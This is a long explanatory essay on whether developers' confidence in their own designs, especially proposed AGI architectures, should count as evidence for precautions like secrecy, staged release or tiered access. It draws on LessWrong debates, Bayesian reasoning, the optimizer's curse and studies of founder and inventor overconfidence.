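# Should a developer's own optimism about a design count as evidence for safety precautions?

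## The argument from a builder's confidence to secrecy

People who develop a powerful technology sometimes take precautions before anyone knows whether it will work, such as keeping the design private, guarding the prototype, or showing it only to a few trusted colleagues. Often their main reason is that they expect the technology to work and it could do great harm, so acting early seems prudent. But inventors, engineers and founders are often far too sure of their own projects, and people disagree about how much a builder's expectation of success should count, both for the builder and for everyone else. A "builder" here is any person or team that develops a design and also judges its prospects. The disagreement is sharpest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but it is older than that. Physicists in the 1930s who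 thought a nuclear chain reaction might be possible argued about whether to publish.

A writer on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, was unsure whether to publish a draft post about an AGI architecture. The architecture looked buildable with existing technology within three to five years, or sooner with serious effort. The writer called this a bold claim and granted that the architecture might well not be feasible, but if it was, a public description could do harm. The writer leaned towards discussing it quietly with people who work on AI safety, who could check the idea and, if it held up, get an early start on keeping that design under control.

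The people who replied had not seen the design, and they disagreed about what to do. One endorsed private discussion and said they usually keep quiet about what current AI lacks, because sharing those ideas speeds up AGI if they are right and does roughly nothing if they are wrong. Another told the writer that the idea was probably wrong, that somebody else had probably already had it, and that secrets don't last long. A third argued that anyone able to build the design should build it, and that anyone unable to is not at the top of the field, so their architecture is unlikely to be correct and they can safely publish it. Someone objected that a person who thinks their idea is so unlikely to be correct has no reason to publish it either.

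### The steps of the argument

Written out, the case for keeping quiet looks like this:

1. The design will probably work.
2. A working design would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or in careless ones.
3. Publishing the design makes it more likely that such people will build or use it.
4. So the builder should keep the design secret.

The conclusion also needs the premise that the harm secrecy avoids outweighs the good publication would do. The commenter who habitually stays silent supplies this premise by assuming that publication has almost no benefit.

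Builders with far more resources have reasoned in much the same way. In January 2016, a few weeks after the AI company OpenAI was founded, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, then one of its backers, about an article on the dangers of open research. OpenAI (2024) later published the email during its dispute with Musk. The concern was that if AI improves very abruptly at some point, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a company that shares everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever favoured sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, but he concluded that as AI drew nearer "it will make sense to start being less open". How much to conceal therefore depended on how close the builders thought they were to building AI.

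Outsiders can argue about the danger of a working design without knowing its details, for instance by asking whom the builder is worried about. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts charitable projects, summarised the literature on dangerous information and separated bad actors from careless ones. Either might learn a new idea, or the practical details of an idea they already had.

People have also argued at length, on general grounds, about whether publication adds to the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts that several researchers with similar models published them anyway because they thought openness helps security more than it harms it. Some wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily replicate the work, which would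 make partial publication futile. Aaron Gokaslan, a critic of the delay, pointed out that people who find flaws in software often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI took several months. Nonlinear's summary suggests a related test, "counterfactual rarity", which is how few other people have the information or will soon have it anyway. Where many do, the summary recommends controlling how people use the information rather than who has it. A builder could therefore have little reason for secrecy even if the design works perfectly.

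### Taking the builder's word for it

The claim that the design will work is harder for an outsider to assess, because it often rests on the builder's word alone. Another LessWrong commenter, who works with language models professionally, thinks that about one breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI. The commenter claims to be able to sketch a concrete research plan and to have stored specific written predictions somewhere safe, but will not name the breakthrough. Readers learn little except that a knowledgeable person is fairly confident. The same difficulty arises with organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI risk, adopted a policy of not disclosing much of its research.

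Some withheld work is different. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are keeping their methods private and have restricted access to the findings, so the public, like the LessWrong readers, cannot check the mathematics. But two competing companies made such findings independently, they told the US government before telling the public, and the government had already mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement. The companies were also describing weaknesses they had found, whereas the LessWrong writer was forecasting what a machine would do if somebody built it.

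Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available is an intermediate case. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. This was a builder's flattering claim about the power of its own product, but the model existed, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and was available to selected partners. The programmer Simon Willison, who is outside the company, thought the restriction was justified (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

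### Three questions about one belief

Asking how much a builder's belief should count runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the confidence evidence that the design will work?
- Is it a reason to take a precaution?
- Does the answer differ for the builder and for an outsider?

A builder's confidence is evidence that a design will work only if builders whose designs will work feel confident more often than builders whose designs will fail. A likelihood ratio expresses how much more often. If every inventor of a perpetual motion machine is certain of success, the next inventor's certainty is not evidence that the machine will work.

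Reasons to act also depend on the stakes. A person who smells a little gas in the kitchen opens a window even while thinking it is probably nothing. A builder with a poor guide to the truth might likewise have enough reason to act, provided the chance of danger is above the action threshold, the point at which a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A builder may also have excellent grounds for expecting success but no reason for secrecy, for example because three competitors already have the design.

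It matters who is judging, because the builder knows the reasons for its confidence, while an outsider may know only that the builder is confident and that many others have been confident about AGI before. Their estimates of success can differ enormously. According to OpenAI's account of its break with Musk, he left in early 2018 after telling the founders that their probability of success was 0, while they kept looking for billions of dollars to continue. Anyone who agreed with Musk would have found no case for secrecy in OpenAI's prospects. Outsiders also face different choices from the builder, who decides whether to publish. A funder decides whether to pay for work it cannot inspect, and other researchers decide whether to change their plans because of that work. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of secret AI research thought these decisions should be kept separate, so that a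 funder could reasonably support someone with a good public record to work on ideas too dangerous to share, without anyone taking instructions based on those ideas.

### Confidence in power and confidence in safety

Optimism about a design can mean confidence that it will work and be highly capable, which is a reason for precautions, or confidence that it will do no harm, which is a reason against them. A blanket rule to discount what builders believe about their own work would therefore loosen precautions in the first case and tighten them in the second.

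One person can easily hold both beliefs, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does within a few sentences of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He observes that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another, and concludes that developers need to slow down. But he opposes stopping. His reasons include the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build more advanced AI first, and his belief that "it is possible to build AI safely". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

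The LessWrong exchange has the same mixture. The writer expected a known architecture to be much easier to keep safe than an unknown one. The commenter who recommended building it thought a scaled-down version would be perfectly safe with limited computing power and no connection to important systems. Someone else replied that a small version may reveal little about a large one, and that builders can convince themselves they have the large one under control. Secrecy doesn't address that last worry, because it only keeps the design from other people. The argument for secrecy assumes that the builder can be trusted with the design and will handle it carefully.

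### Inside view and outside view

An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one based on how similar past cases turned out. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates both with a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year's work, he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as the rest because he had not connected what he knew of other teams with his forecast for this one. The book took eight more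 years to finish, and nobody used it.

The similar teams are the reference class, and the 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within such a class. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. He recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. To guess the height of an unknown woman in New York, for example, one would start with the city's average for women and go higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. A builder's detailed reasons for expecting success would be treated as such an adjustment. Much of the disagreement is about how large that adjustment should be and what starting point to use.

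### False alarms, misses and dangerous truths

A builder deciding whether to keep a design secret can make two kinds of error. Guarding a design that could never have worked is a false alarm, like a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. If the builder publishes a design that works and somebody uses it to do great damage, that is a miss, like a detector staying silent in a fire. In *The smoke detector principle*, the physician Randolph Nesse (2018) uses this comparison to explain why pain, vomiting and anxiety so often occur when nothing is badly wrong. Such responses do the body little harm, and failing to respond to a real threat can be fatal, so a well-regulated body tolerates many false alarms. Better information allows fewer of them without reducing safety.

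This reasoning holds only if the response has minor downsides, and it is not obvious that secrecy's downsides are minor. Nonlinear's summary lists lost scientific progress, talented people who stay away from a field that looks empty, and staff who cannot see what their project is for.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), mentions a burglar who learns where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home. Sometimes the hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In other cases a general idea is enough. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside the harm that false information can do, so a blueprint for an AGI that cannot work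 is not an information hazard as a blueprint, even if some of its ideas are sound and useful to others. A builder who applies the term to an untested design has already assumed that it works. Nonlinear's summary suggests "potential information hazard" when there is only some chance of harm.

### Precautions short of secrecy

Developers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) sets out choices about what to release, from a runnable system to a paper with few details, and when to release it. A developer can fix a date in advance, review the risk every two months or so, or wait for an outside event, such as someone else publishing the same technique. In a staged release, the developer puts out successively more powerful versions. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months, while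 it and outside partners studied the effects, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes. Such plans can fail. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before it released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the weights leaked 12 days later.

That makes security a precaution in its own right, and developers can secure a system without hiding what it can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI forecasting group AI Futures argues for a compromise in which the public would know what the latest systems can do, scientists could study them and criticise the developer's case that they are safe, and terrorists would still not have the weights. Developers can also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April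 by giving selected partners a model with strong hacking abilities, and by October security teams could apply to the company for one of three tiers of access.

Outside reviewers do not have to rely on the builder's word. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

Amodei has also suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it in its own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in AI Futures' model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly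 worse.

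## How much evidence a builder's confidence is

Delays, tiered access and secrecy all have drawbacks, and whether a builder should accept them depends partly on how likely the design is to work. The builder's expectation that it will work should change our estimate of that probability. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change.

### A worked example

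The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. To take account of a piece of evidence, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 design in 1,000 would work and be dangerous, and that builders are confident in 90% of those designs and 60% of all others. Out of 100,000 designs, 100 would work and be dangerous, and 90 of those would have confident builders, as would 59,940 of the other 99,900. If a builder is confident, the probability that the design would work and be dangerous is therefore 90 in 60,030, or about 0.15%, up from 0.1%. This increase reflects a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5.

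The 90% is how often builders of dangerous designs feel confident, not the chance that a confident builder is right. A builder's stated confidence can be misread in the same way. If people with hopeless designs say "I'm 95% sure" two thirds as often as people with good ones, the statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of the design being good.

Doubt is more informative than confidence here. Builders are doubtful in 10% of the dangerous cases and 40% of the others, a ratio of 0.25, so a builder's doubt reduces the odds of danger to a quarter of what they were. When nearly everyone in a group is enthusiastic, a member who says the design probably won't work is worth listening to.

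A stricter signal would be much stronger evidence than confidence. If a test result turned up for 60% of the dangerous designs and only 3% of the others, its ratio would be 20 and the probability would rise to about 2%. A demonstration or a favourable outside review might distinguish the two groups that well. Two such signals would have a combined ratio of 400, provided they don't tend to be wrong about the same designs.

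| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder is doubtful | 0.25 | 0.025% | 2.7% |
| The builder is confident | 1.5 | 0.15% | 14% |
| One stricter signal | 20 | 2% | 69% |
| Two independent stricter signals | 400 | 29% | 98% |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the starting figure, which depends on which past cases one compares the design with. Two people can agree completely on how much evidence a builder's confidence provides and still reach figures that differ by a factor of a hundred.

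The example's non-dangerous group also combines designs that would fail with designs that would work and do no harm. Builders of working, harmless designs are confident too, and they are right to be. So even if a builder is excellent at judging what will work, their confidence may be only weak evidence of danger, unless a design that works would almost automatically be dangerous.

### Why confidence discriminates poorly

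The real ratio is probably low, partly because of vanity but mainly because people who think a design is hopeless seldom spend years building it. Suppose ten equally able engineers assess the same bad idea and make different errors. Nine drop the idea, and the one who goes ahead is the one whose error favored it most. A survey of builders will then find that nearly all of them are confident, because the engineers who doubted the design didn't become its builders.

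Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that even rational people can be overoptimistic if they start from different beliefs. Someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. In his model, such people also blame failures on outside circumstances and credit successes to their own choice, which suggests that experience will correct them only slowly. In a related laboratory experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, described in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), participants who ranked themselves too highly against others were more likely to enter markets where rewards depended on outperforming competitors.

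Builders also choose among their own ideas, and the idea that looks best tends to be overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and a builder estimates the value of each with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error, and on average it will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely the errors spread). *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes an AI textbook that extends the example to 30 options, where the winner is overrated by about two standard deviations. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias even when each estimate is unbiased, and the bias grows with the number of ideas a builder has considered and rejected.

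The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may well be the best one to pick, and that the mistake is to take its estimate at face value afterwards. But the choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, and that estimate is very accurate. The other nine estimates can be off by as much as 20 or so, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had generated those nine estimates from boxes that all held 45 coins, so anybody who chose the box labelled 60 would have got fewer coins than from the one labelled 50. A radical new AI architecture is like one of the nine boxes with rough estimates, and a modest improvement to an existing system is like the box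 with the accurate one.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to pull the estimate back towards what one would have expected before the analysis. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the share of the gap to keep is

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. When the errors spread as widely as the true values, the best guess lies halfway between the estimate and the average. When they spread three times as widely, it keeps only a tenth of the gap. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply a more elaborate correction of this kind at Meta, where the product experiments that the company selects for launch tend to have inflated results. The inflation does most damage when experiments are too small to measure an effect well. How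 best to correct it also depends on what the decision-maker wants the estimate for, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026).

Readers of the LessWrong post objected that the correction needs a prior estimate and that nobody had told them which to use. This is a serious difficulty for AGI because there are no finished examples to average over. Another reader observed that the curse matters less when the options differ a great deal, because the best-looking option is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this when they corrected an error in their original simulations and found that disappointment still shrinks as the true values move apart. Someone who thinks that most AGI designs are worthless and a few are enormously powerful could use this to defend a builder's judgement. But the differences have to be large compared with the builder's errors, which could also be very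 large for a kind of machine that nobody has yet built.

The curse inflates the builder's estimate of whatever quality they used to choose the design. A team that picks the design that looks most powerful will tend to overrate its power, and the same happens with safety when a team picks the design that looks safest.

A builder's confidence is weaker evidence for outsiders when funding depends on it. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg considers whether poor cost and traffic forecasts for large infrastructure projects come from honest technical error, sincere optimism, or deliberate overstatement by promoters who want their own project to win the funding. He rejects technical error because honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the truth and diminish with practice, whereas he found that the forecasts mostly erred in the promoters' favour and had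 not improved over decades. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction ended up 80% over budget.

An outsider often can't tell whether a builder is sincerely optimistic or deliberately overstating, but the difference hardly affects the likelihood ratio. Teams learn to sound sure if funders back only those that do. If 98% of teams with good designs and 95% of teams with bad ones claim that success is likely, the ratio is 1.03, and the claim is almost no evidence that the design is good. A builder who exaggerates on purpose, however, knows it and can use their private estimate instead.

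Funders are hardly a neutral check either. In *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, Jehiel (2018) models investors who judge a new project by how similar-looking past ones turned out. They see results only for projects that earlier investors chose to carry out, and those investors also had favourable information of their own. A new project that looks just as good has not been screened this way, so the investors expect too much of it and invest too much. Adding rational investors to the market makes the others even more optimistic. The bias would disappear if all investors received identical information.

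### What makes confidence more informative

A builder's confidence is better evidence if the builder has a record of being confident about a larger share of the designs that worked than of the designs that failed, so the record has to include failures. Suppose a builder wrote down a forecast for each of 40 earlier designs, of which 10 worked and 30 didn't. The builder was confident about 8 of the successes and 3 of the failures, which is 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a ratio of 8. A colleague who was confident about all 40 designs was right about every success but has a ratio of 1, so the colleague's confidence doesn't help predict which designs will work.

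The share of a developer's confident forecasts that came true isn't enough to show how much evidence their confidence provides. If nine in ten small upgrades to existing products succeed, a developer who makes them can be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. A good record on upgrades may also be weak evidence of good judgement about AGI. And a run of correct forecasts is weaker evidence if we chose the forecaster for having the best record out of a thousand. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to choosing whom to believe.

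Specific claims are better evidence because they can turn out to be wrong. Almost any builder can say "the approach is promising" about almost any design, but it is much harder to say truthfully of a bad one that "the system will pass this test by June, and nothing like it has passed before." When the LessWrong commenter who had stored predictions about an unnamed breakthrough would not describe it, another reader asked for at least a date after which the commenter would count the idea as refuted. Even a date would have helped a little. *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts* did give a time frame, since its writer thought an architecture might be buildable in three to five years, but the writer had to decide whether to publish long before that time was up.

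Some designs are hard to test early. One AGI researcher, who had been refining the same design since about 1996, told his readers that he was no fool, that he was not self-deluded in any shallow or obvious way, and that he really believed the design could work. He estimated that the implementation was perhaps 40% complete, and added that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of what a whole brain can do. If he was right about that, an unimpressive partial system is roughly what one would see whether or not the finished design was going to work, so the years of building give an outsider very little evidence either way. A claim about a component, such as that it will learn a certain task from fewer examples than existing methods need, would be more useful because it could be proved wrong early.

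### The builder's own calculation

The discussion so far has been about someone else's confidence. Builders judging their own confidence are in a different position, because that confidence comes from having weighed the evidence.

Suppose a builder starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, then gets a test result with a likelihood ratio of 20 and works out a theoretical argument with a ratio of 10. The odds become 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%, and the builder now feels rather hopeful. If the builder then multiplies the odds by another 1.5, on the grounds that hopeful builders are right more often than gloomy ones, the probability rises to 23% without any new evidence. The hope came from the test and the argument, which the builder has already counted. Counting both in full a second time would raise the probability to almost 98%.

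How often similar people have been wrong is new information, because the test and the argument don't include it. Suppose the builder learns that three quarters of people who report such evidence have misread it, perhaps because of a bug in the test or a gap in the argument. If misread evidence is worth nothing, there is a one in four chance that the right estimate is 17% and a three in four chance that it is still 0.1%, which averages out at about 4%. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes this sort of correction as "updating on whether I actually occupy the epistemic state that I think I occupy". Seymour Fox's knowledge of other textbook teams was also new information, since he had left it out of his forecast.

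Double counting can also make an estimate too pessimistic. A builder who has already lowered the estimate because people like them tend to be too hopeful shouldn't lower it again each time a critic mentions the same tendency. Keeping a record of what has gone into the estimate prevents double counting in either direction.

An outsider who knows none of the reasons for a builder's confidence can reasonably treat the confidence as evidence that good reasons exist. Once the builder shares the test results, the outsider should judge those and give the confidence little further weight. It may still deserve some, because an engineer who has watched hundreds of systems being trained may have a sense of what is going well that is hard to put into a report, and the engineer's optimism could partly reflect that sense.

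Double counting is easy to miss in a team. If ten people each gave independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 58 and the probability would rise from 0.1% to over 5%. But if nine of them are confident because they trust the founder, there is only one independent judgement and the probability rises only to 0.15%. *The problem of graceful deference* gives an example from AI safety research. When asked in 2016 why they were working on decision theory, its author would give a chain of reasoning about the design of artificial agents. They now wish they had said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent thinker in the field, had been working on it, and because it seemed interesting and they knew mathematics. The author adds that the longer explanation was also true, but a listener who heard it from several people would have counted several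 independent thinkers where there may have been one. Asking team members what they believed before they joined, and what changed their minds, would help distinguish independent judgement from deference.

In these examples the builder ends at about 4% and the outsider at 0.15%. The figures differ because only the builder has seen the evidence, and neither is a mistake.

### From "new to me" to "I must hide it"

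Many builders have another reason to think they have something dangerous, which is that nobody else seems to be working on it. On LessWrong, somebody who was unsure whom to trust with powerful ideas received an answer that took this reasoning apart. The answer describes a train of thought that goes roughly like this:

1. There is a lot of potential in this idea.
2. I hadn't thought of it before, and I hadn't done anything about it.
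3. My not having thought of it fully explains why I hadn't done anything.
4. So my first impression of its potential is probably about right, and the implications are huge.
5. Other people aren't pursuing it, probably because they haven't thought of it either.
6. The idea is powerful, so I shouldn't share it.

According to the answer, some of these steps are usually correct, but the last one rarely follows.

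The second step is usually true and harmless. The third answers a fair objection, which asks why the owner ignored such a supposedly good idea for years. The owner can adequately reply that they didn't know about it, but this only removes a reason for doubt. The fourth step mistakes that for support, even though someone who has just had an idea has seldom had time to find the other objections to it.

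The fifth step relies on one of several possible explanations for why other people seem inactive. They may have considered the idea and found the flaw. They may have tried it, failed and not published the result, or they may be working on it quietly for the same reasons the newcomer wants to keep quiet. The answer's author thinks the most common explanation is that people don't believe in hypothetical possibilities of this kind.

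Most of these explanations weaken the case for secrecy. If the idea has a fatal flaw or competitors already have it, there is little to protect. If people have heard of the idea and don't take it seriously, another description from a stranger is unlikely to change their minds, although a working prototype might. The author reports becoming more open about things that had seemed to need caution, and mostly finding that no one cared. That is one person's experience, and it is better evidence about ideas than about working machines.

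A chain of fairly plausible steps may be implausible as a whole. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the idea is as powerful as it looks, a 1 in 4 chance that nobody else has it if so, and an even chance that publishing would then bring a harmful use closer. The chance that all three hold is 1 in 80. The first two also tend to conflict, since several people are likely to have had an idea that is both powerful and fairly easy to think of.

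Novelty also comes in degrees. A commenter on *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a post about keeping other people's dangerous ideas private, suggests that someone who would have found an idea within a week anyway should have to keep it secret for only a week. For a builder, the corresponding question is how long rivals would take to find the same idea without help, and whether the idea was new to the builder is a poor guide to that.

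The person who had asked for advice accepted the general point but thought a good researcher could make the whole inference work at least some of the time, and wanted to discuss actual examples. The person who answered had already granted obvious exceptions, such as a method for making a nuclear weapon in a garage. That case is different because the weapon's destructive power is beyond dispute and physicists could check whether the method would work. With an untested architecture for AGI, the danger is open to dispute at the outset, and experts can't yet check whether the design would work.

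### Holding builders to what they tell investors

Outsiders don't have to share a builder's confidence to ask the builder to act on it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the AI researcher Russell complained about colleagues who played down the risks of superhuman AI by saying it would never exist. He thought it odd to defend a field by predicting that it would fail at its own goal, and compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure.

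Applied to a company, the argument is that a builder who tells investors that success is likely can't tell everyone else that the danger is remote because the thing will never work. The arithmetic is short:

chance of catastrophe from the design = chance that it works × chance of catastrophe if it works

Suppose a company tells investors that it has a 20% chance of building AGI within ten years, and tells regulators that the chance of its AGI causing a catastrophe in that time is 1 in 10,000. Both can be true only if the chance of a working AGI causing a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 2,000. The company may believe that, but it would have to justify it to the regulators with an argument about safety, because the 20% already accounts for how hard AGI is to build.

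The company may have an honest explanation for telling investors and regulators different things. "Success" may have meant a profitable chatbot to investors and AGI to regulators. The two statements may have referred to different dates. Or the company may never have told investors that success was likely. In a 2008 post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky about AI, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool asking for money to develop tools that would bring it enormous gains. He grants that a very small chance of such gains might be enough to attract an investor, then asks what would convince anyone that the firm had even that chance. So a large investment may show only that somebody thinks the chance is worth a bet. A company that told investors it had a 1% chance is still committed to that estimate, and can't consistently tell regulators that it will never succeed.

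A developer could also restore consistency by admitting that the pitch was exaggerated, but that would mean the developer had misled the investors.

An outsider can't learn from any of this whether the design will work. A man who believes that the old grenade in his garage is live, and leaves the door unlocked, is behaving recklessly given that belief. Neighbours who know it's a replica can still tell him so, but they have no need to evacuate the street. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI company is deluded can consistently say that it ought to take precautions, given what it claims to believe, while expecting nothing to come of the design. Anyone who invests in the company because they share its expectations has the same obligation as the company.

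Russell told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers of superintelligent systems (Forster, in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Their warnings about those dangers fit their sales pitches better than denials would. But when a warning and a pitch rest on the same expectation of success, an outsider who has already counted the pitch shouldn't count the warning as further evidence that the design will work.

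## How overconfident inventors, founders and engineers are

Founders sound sure of themselves even in surveys, when they have no investor to persuade. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed answers from 2,994 members of an American small-business federation who had become owners in 1984 or 1985. About two thirds had started their firms, most of the others had bought theirs, and nearly half were in retail. The typical owner had been running the business for a year. The researchers asked owners for the chances out of ten that their own business would succeed, and that any business like it would.

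On average, the owners rated their own businesses' chances of success at 8.1 out of ten and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third rated their own chances at ten out of ten. Most (68%) thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse.

Owners can overestimate their chance of success, or they can rate their own business too highly relative to others. The first error is hard to establish here. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of firms closed or changed hands within five years, which makes the owners' average rating of 8.1 look far too high, but the researchers didn't define success, and an owner who sells at a profit hasn't failed. The evidence for the second error doesn't depend on a definition of success. If the owners were fairly typical of their trades, their businesses should succeed about as often as similar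 ones, so their average ratings for the two should match. Some of the weakest new firms had perhaps closed before the survey, which would justify part of the gap, but owners who had just started were as optimistic as those who had lasted 16 months or more.

Cooper and colleagues also checked whether optimism correlated with factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience, business partners and starting capital. Nine such factors explained about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves, so poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. We would expect this result if the likelihood ratio of a founder's confidence were close to 1, but it doesn't prove that, because the researchers had not yet followed the firms to see which succeeded.

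### Inventors who carry on

Independent inventors face much worse odds than shopkeepers. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions, of which only 7 to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, so about 30 inventions, under 3% of the sample, at least broke even.

A survey of Canadian inventors (780 of them, according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*) found that, of those advised by an expert to stop, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* reports that optimists in this group spent 166% more than pessimists, and that someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Inventors were also more overconfident in their own judgement than the general population, but this had no effect on whether they persisted.

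Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, studied clients of a Canadian agency that evaluates inventions. He similarly found that optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over the outcome mattered to whether inventors continued against advice, but overconfidence in judgement didn't. The more time inventors had put into an invention, the more likely they were to discount the expert's advice. If people persist partly because of the time they have already put in, then persistence after twenty years of work is weaker evidence of a good design than it seems.

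### Betting on one's own skill

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) describes an experiment, played for real money, on people who rank themselves too highly. In each round, 12 to 16 participants separately decided whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight of them. Anyone who stayed out kept $10. Entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, and the rest lost their $10. The ranking depended on chance in half the rounds and on skill at puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events in the other half. Nobody learned their rank until the end.

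When the market is full, the entrants' combined profit is

$50 − $10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

so five entrants too many are enough to wipe it out. Combined profit averaged $16.87 in the rounds that depended on chance and −$1.56 in those that depended on skill, a difference of nearly two extra entrants per round. It was larger still, at nearly three, among people who had volunteered after hearing that knowledge of sports and current events would pay. They seem to have known that they were good at trivia without allowing for the fact that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. A gifted AI researcher whose competitors are all gifted AI researchers could easily do the same.

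A later attempt to repeat the experiment mostly failed. Camerer and Lovallo had used only men in six of their eight sessions, so Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, recruited 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand. Combined profit was $29.27 in the chance rounds and $26.15 in the skill rounds, a difference equal to about a third of an extra entrant. If skill had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up by luck about 19% of the time. Leaving out two sessions that could not be properly compared made the result a little stronger, but it was still weak. Volunteering for a test of skill reduced entry, because the women who volunteered did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, which used an adding task, neither skill nor volunteering had any effect.

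The two experiments differed in the sex of their participants, but the new one also took place in another country some years later and used mazes instead of the original puzzles. So it is hard to say whether the 1999 result holds only for men or was never very reliable. Grieco and Hogarth also dispute the explanation. They attribute the result to people's liking for uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, not to overconfidence. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but overestimate everyone else's even more, so they rank themselves too low. Building AGI is among the most difficult tasks, so it is unclear whether its builders would rank themselves too high or too low.

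### How long it will take

There is much stronger evidence that people underestimate how long their work will take. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

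That last result points to another error, which is being too sure that the answer lies within a narrow range. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* reports that when American finance chiefs forecast the next year's stock market return, they gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it, but the return fell inside the range 33% of the time.

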